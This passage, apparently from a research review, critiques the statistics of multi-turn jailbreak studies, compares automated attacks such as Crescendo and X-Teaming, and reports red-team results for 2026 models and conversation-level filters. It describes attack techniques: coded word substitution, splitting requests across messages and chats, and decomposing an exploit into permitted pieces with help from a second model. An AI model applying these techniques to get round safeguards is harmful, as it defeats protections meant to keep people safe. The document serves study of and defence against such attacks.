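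Retries complicate another result about context. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025, first drafted in June 2024), Yang, Xiao and colleagues followed each of 320 jailbreak attempts with ten unrelated harmful questions. Averaged over 15 models, 9% to 12% of the 320 questions failed as opening questions but were answered as follow-ups, depending on the attack method. They call this gain a "free lunch" for the attacker. But the 3,200 follow-ups were spread over 320 questions, so each question came up about ten times on average. A 1% chance of an answer each time would be enough to produce a gain of about 10%, even if the earlier conversation had no effect.

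### The same request in one message or several

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) kept the wording of a request almost identical and changed only the number of messages. They put each request in a simple word code. In their harmless example, "build an interesting birdhouse" stands for "write an academic paper". A model received the code and the request either in one message or in pieces over several.

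They tested 382 prompts across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and labelled the results by hand. The single message succeeded 21.0% of the time and the series of messages 24.1%, so splitting the text made little difference on average. When the models worked out the code, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%, which suggests a somewhat larger advantage for several messages.

Gibbs and colleagues put more weight on prompts that worked in only one form. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. They conclude that a developer who tests only single messages will miss many weaknesses.

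That is sensible advice, but the figures are weak evidence for it because Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once in each form. If every prompt had a 24% chance of success on every run, in either form, 86% of the prompts that succeeded at least once in two runs would succeed in only one of them. The direction of the difference is more informative than its size. But the percentages for Claude 3 Opus match five prompts that succeeded only in one form and one that succeeded only in the other, out of just 12 successes, and six coin tosses come out at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that chance may have affected the size of the effect, though they doubt that it explains all of it.

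Unlike Crescendo, their attack cuts a fixed text into pieces and doesn't build on the model's replies. They point out that a Crescendo conversation can't be put into a single message and remain the same attack.

Later papers disagree about whether extra turns help an attacker. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to talk another into breaking its rules. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's best success rate during training was 77.4% with up to three messages and 73.1% with one message and a higher text limit. Both versions ended up using short, direct requests of about 70 tokens, so the extra turns helped the attacker little. In *MultiBreak* (2026), multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn ones when each got one attempt, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, a separate tool wrote the single-turn versions, and the conversations were sorted by how many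 turns a successful jailbreak had needed. If the conversations were chosen because they had already worked, the comparison favours multi-turn attacks.

There is still good evidence that earlier turns can matter. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, asking related questions first helped far more than asking the same number of unrelated ones, and retries can't explain that difference. The evidence that a multi-turn attack beats the same number of well-chosen single messages is much weaker. Chain of Attack, for instance, had only a small lead over the single-message method PAIR.

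### Five multi-turn attacks with equal budgets

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Crescendo with four other automated multi-turn attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench. Each method first ran with its usual settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. A second test limited each method to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts, and counted a success only if three AI judges all agreed.

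The table gives the share of requests that succeeded under each method's own settings and judge, followed by the share under the strict limits and all three judges:

| Attack | GPT-4o, own settings | GPT-4o, strict | GPT-5, own settings | GPT-5, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
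| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

Crescendo ranked fourth on GPT-4o under the original settings and first under the strict ones. The smaller budget did not lower its success rate, but that change alone lowered ActorBreaker's by 34 percentage points on GPT-4o. ActorBreaker can start again with a new approach. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell mostly because of the stricter judging. With its usual budget, its rate on GPT-4o dropped from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree.

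Zhang and colleagues also replaced parts of Crescendo with parts of the other methods. Success fell most when they replaced the part that writes the next message. The two strongest methods, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message in response to the conversation so far, which supports Microsoft's view that adapting to the model's replies is important. The study has no single-turn attack for comparison, so it doesn't show whether ten separate attempts would have achieved more than one conversation of ten exchanges.

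GPT-5, released in 2025, resisted all five methods much better than GPT-4o. The strongest attack on it under strict conditions succeeded on about a quarter of the requests. Zhang and colleagues caution that such figures describe a whole commercial system, so OpenAI's filters may account for some of the resistance. A single message containing invented reasoning could also jailbreak GPT-5 and other models, so resistance to gradual conversations doesn't guarantee resistance to other kinds of fabricated text.

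### How models released in 2026 fare

Developers now test long and multi-turn attacks before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions, but gives no figures for this. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Those figures aren't specific to long conversations.

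Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes tests in which a simulated user gradually steers the conversation toward a harmful outcome. Overall, the new model did about as well as Mythos 5. It did better with the instructions that Anthropic gives it on its own chat site than without them. The same was true of single harmful requests, where 94.67% of responses were harmless through the API without those instructions and 99.53% were harmless on the site. The API, where the model did worse, is also where a user can most easily invent assistant turns. These tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

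Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards in place against an automated attacker that seeks help with cyberattacks. The attacker can make 400 calls, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation, as Crescendo's automated version does after a refusal. This is a demanding test because, if each call were an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, 400 calls would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

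Outside testers had little success too. The security company Gray Swan used its own automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful information on two of the 200, both dual-use. The attacker draws on techniques from people who compete in Gray Swan's public red-teaming arena, so their methods are now used directly in tests of new models.

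### Filters that read the whole conversation

Giving a filter the whole conversation seems an obvious defence against an attack spread over several messages, and Microsoft had reported good results with it in 2024. The experiments by Gibbs and colleagues show that it can also backfire. They tested two filters on their coded multi-turn attacks, one built with the toolkit NeMo Guardrails and one of their own. Each used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to decide whether to block a message:

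| Filter | Attacks missed, one message at a time | Attacks missed, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% |
| Their own filter with GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% |
| Either filter with GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-3.5, both filters missed more attacks when they were given more text. With GPT-4, they missed none, but the NeMo filter also blocked 96.1% of completely harmless coded conversations, which would make it useless in practice. The paper's own filter with GPT-4 blocked only 2.1% of those, but it still blocked 35.7% of harmless conversations that contained toxic words, so it could block someone asking how to prevent domestic abuse. Checking the whole conversation therefore helps only if the filter's model is capable enough to understand it, and a low rate of missed attacks is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms.

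More developers have since adopted the idea. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an assessment of open models, recommends context-aware filters against multi-turn attacks. OpenAI reports that it improved how its safeguards for Astra handle "cross conversation context". The phrase could refer to earlier messages in the same conversation or to a user's other conversations, and the difference matters because an attacker can open a new chat.

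According to Anthropic, testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known software exploits with Fable 5.1. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and its safeguards blocked requests that revealed the goal. But in ten sessions they got related material by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explanations and small utilities. In four of these sessions, they produced an exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. In one of the four, they asked Fable 5.1 for parts in separate conversations.

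Anthropic plays down these cases because they took a lot of manual work and because it expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. That may be right, but the method is hard to catch with a filter that reads one conversation at a time. Crescendo hides its goal from someone who reads only the latest message, while an attacker who splits the work between several chats and a second model can hide the goal even from someone who reads all of any one conversation.
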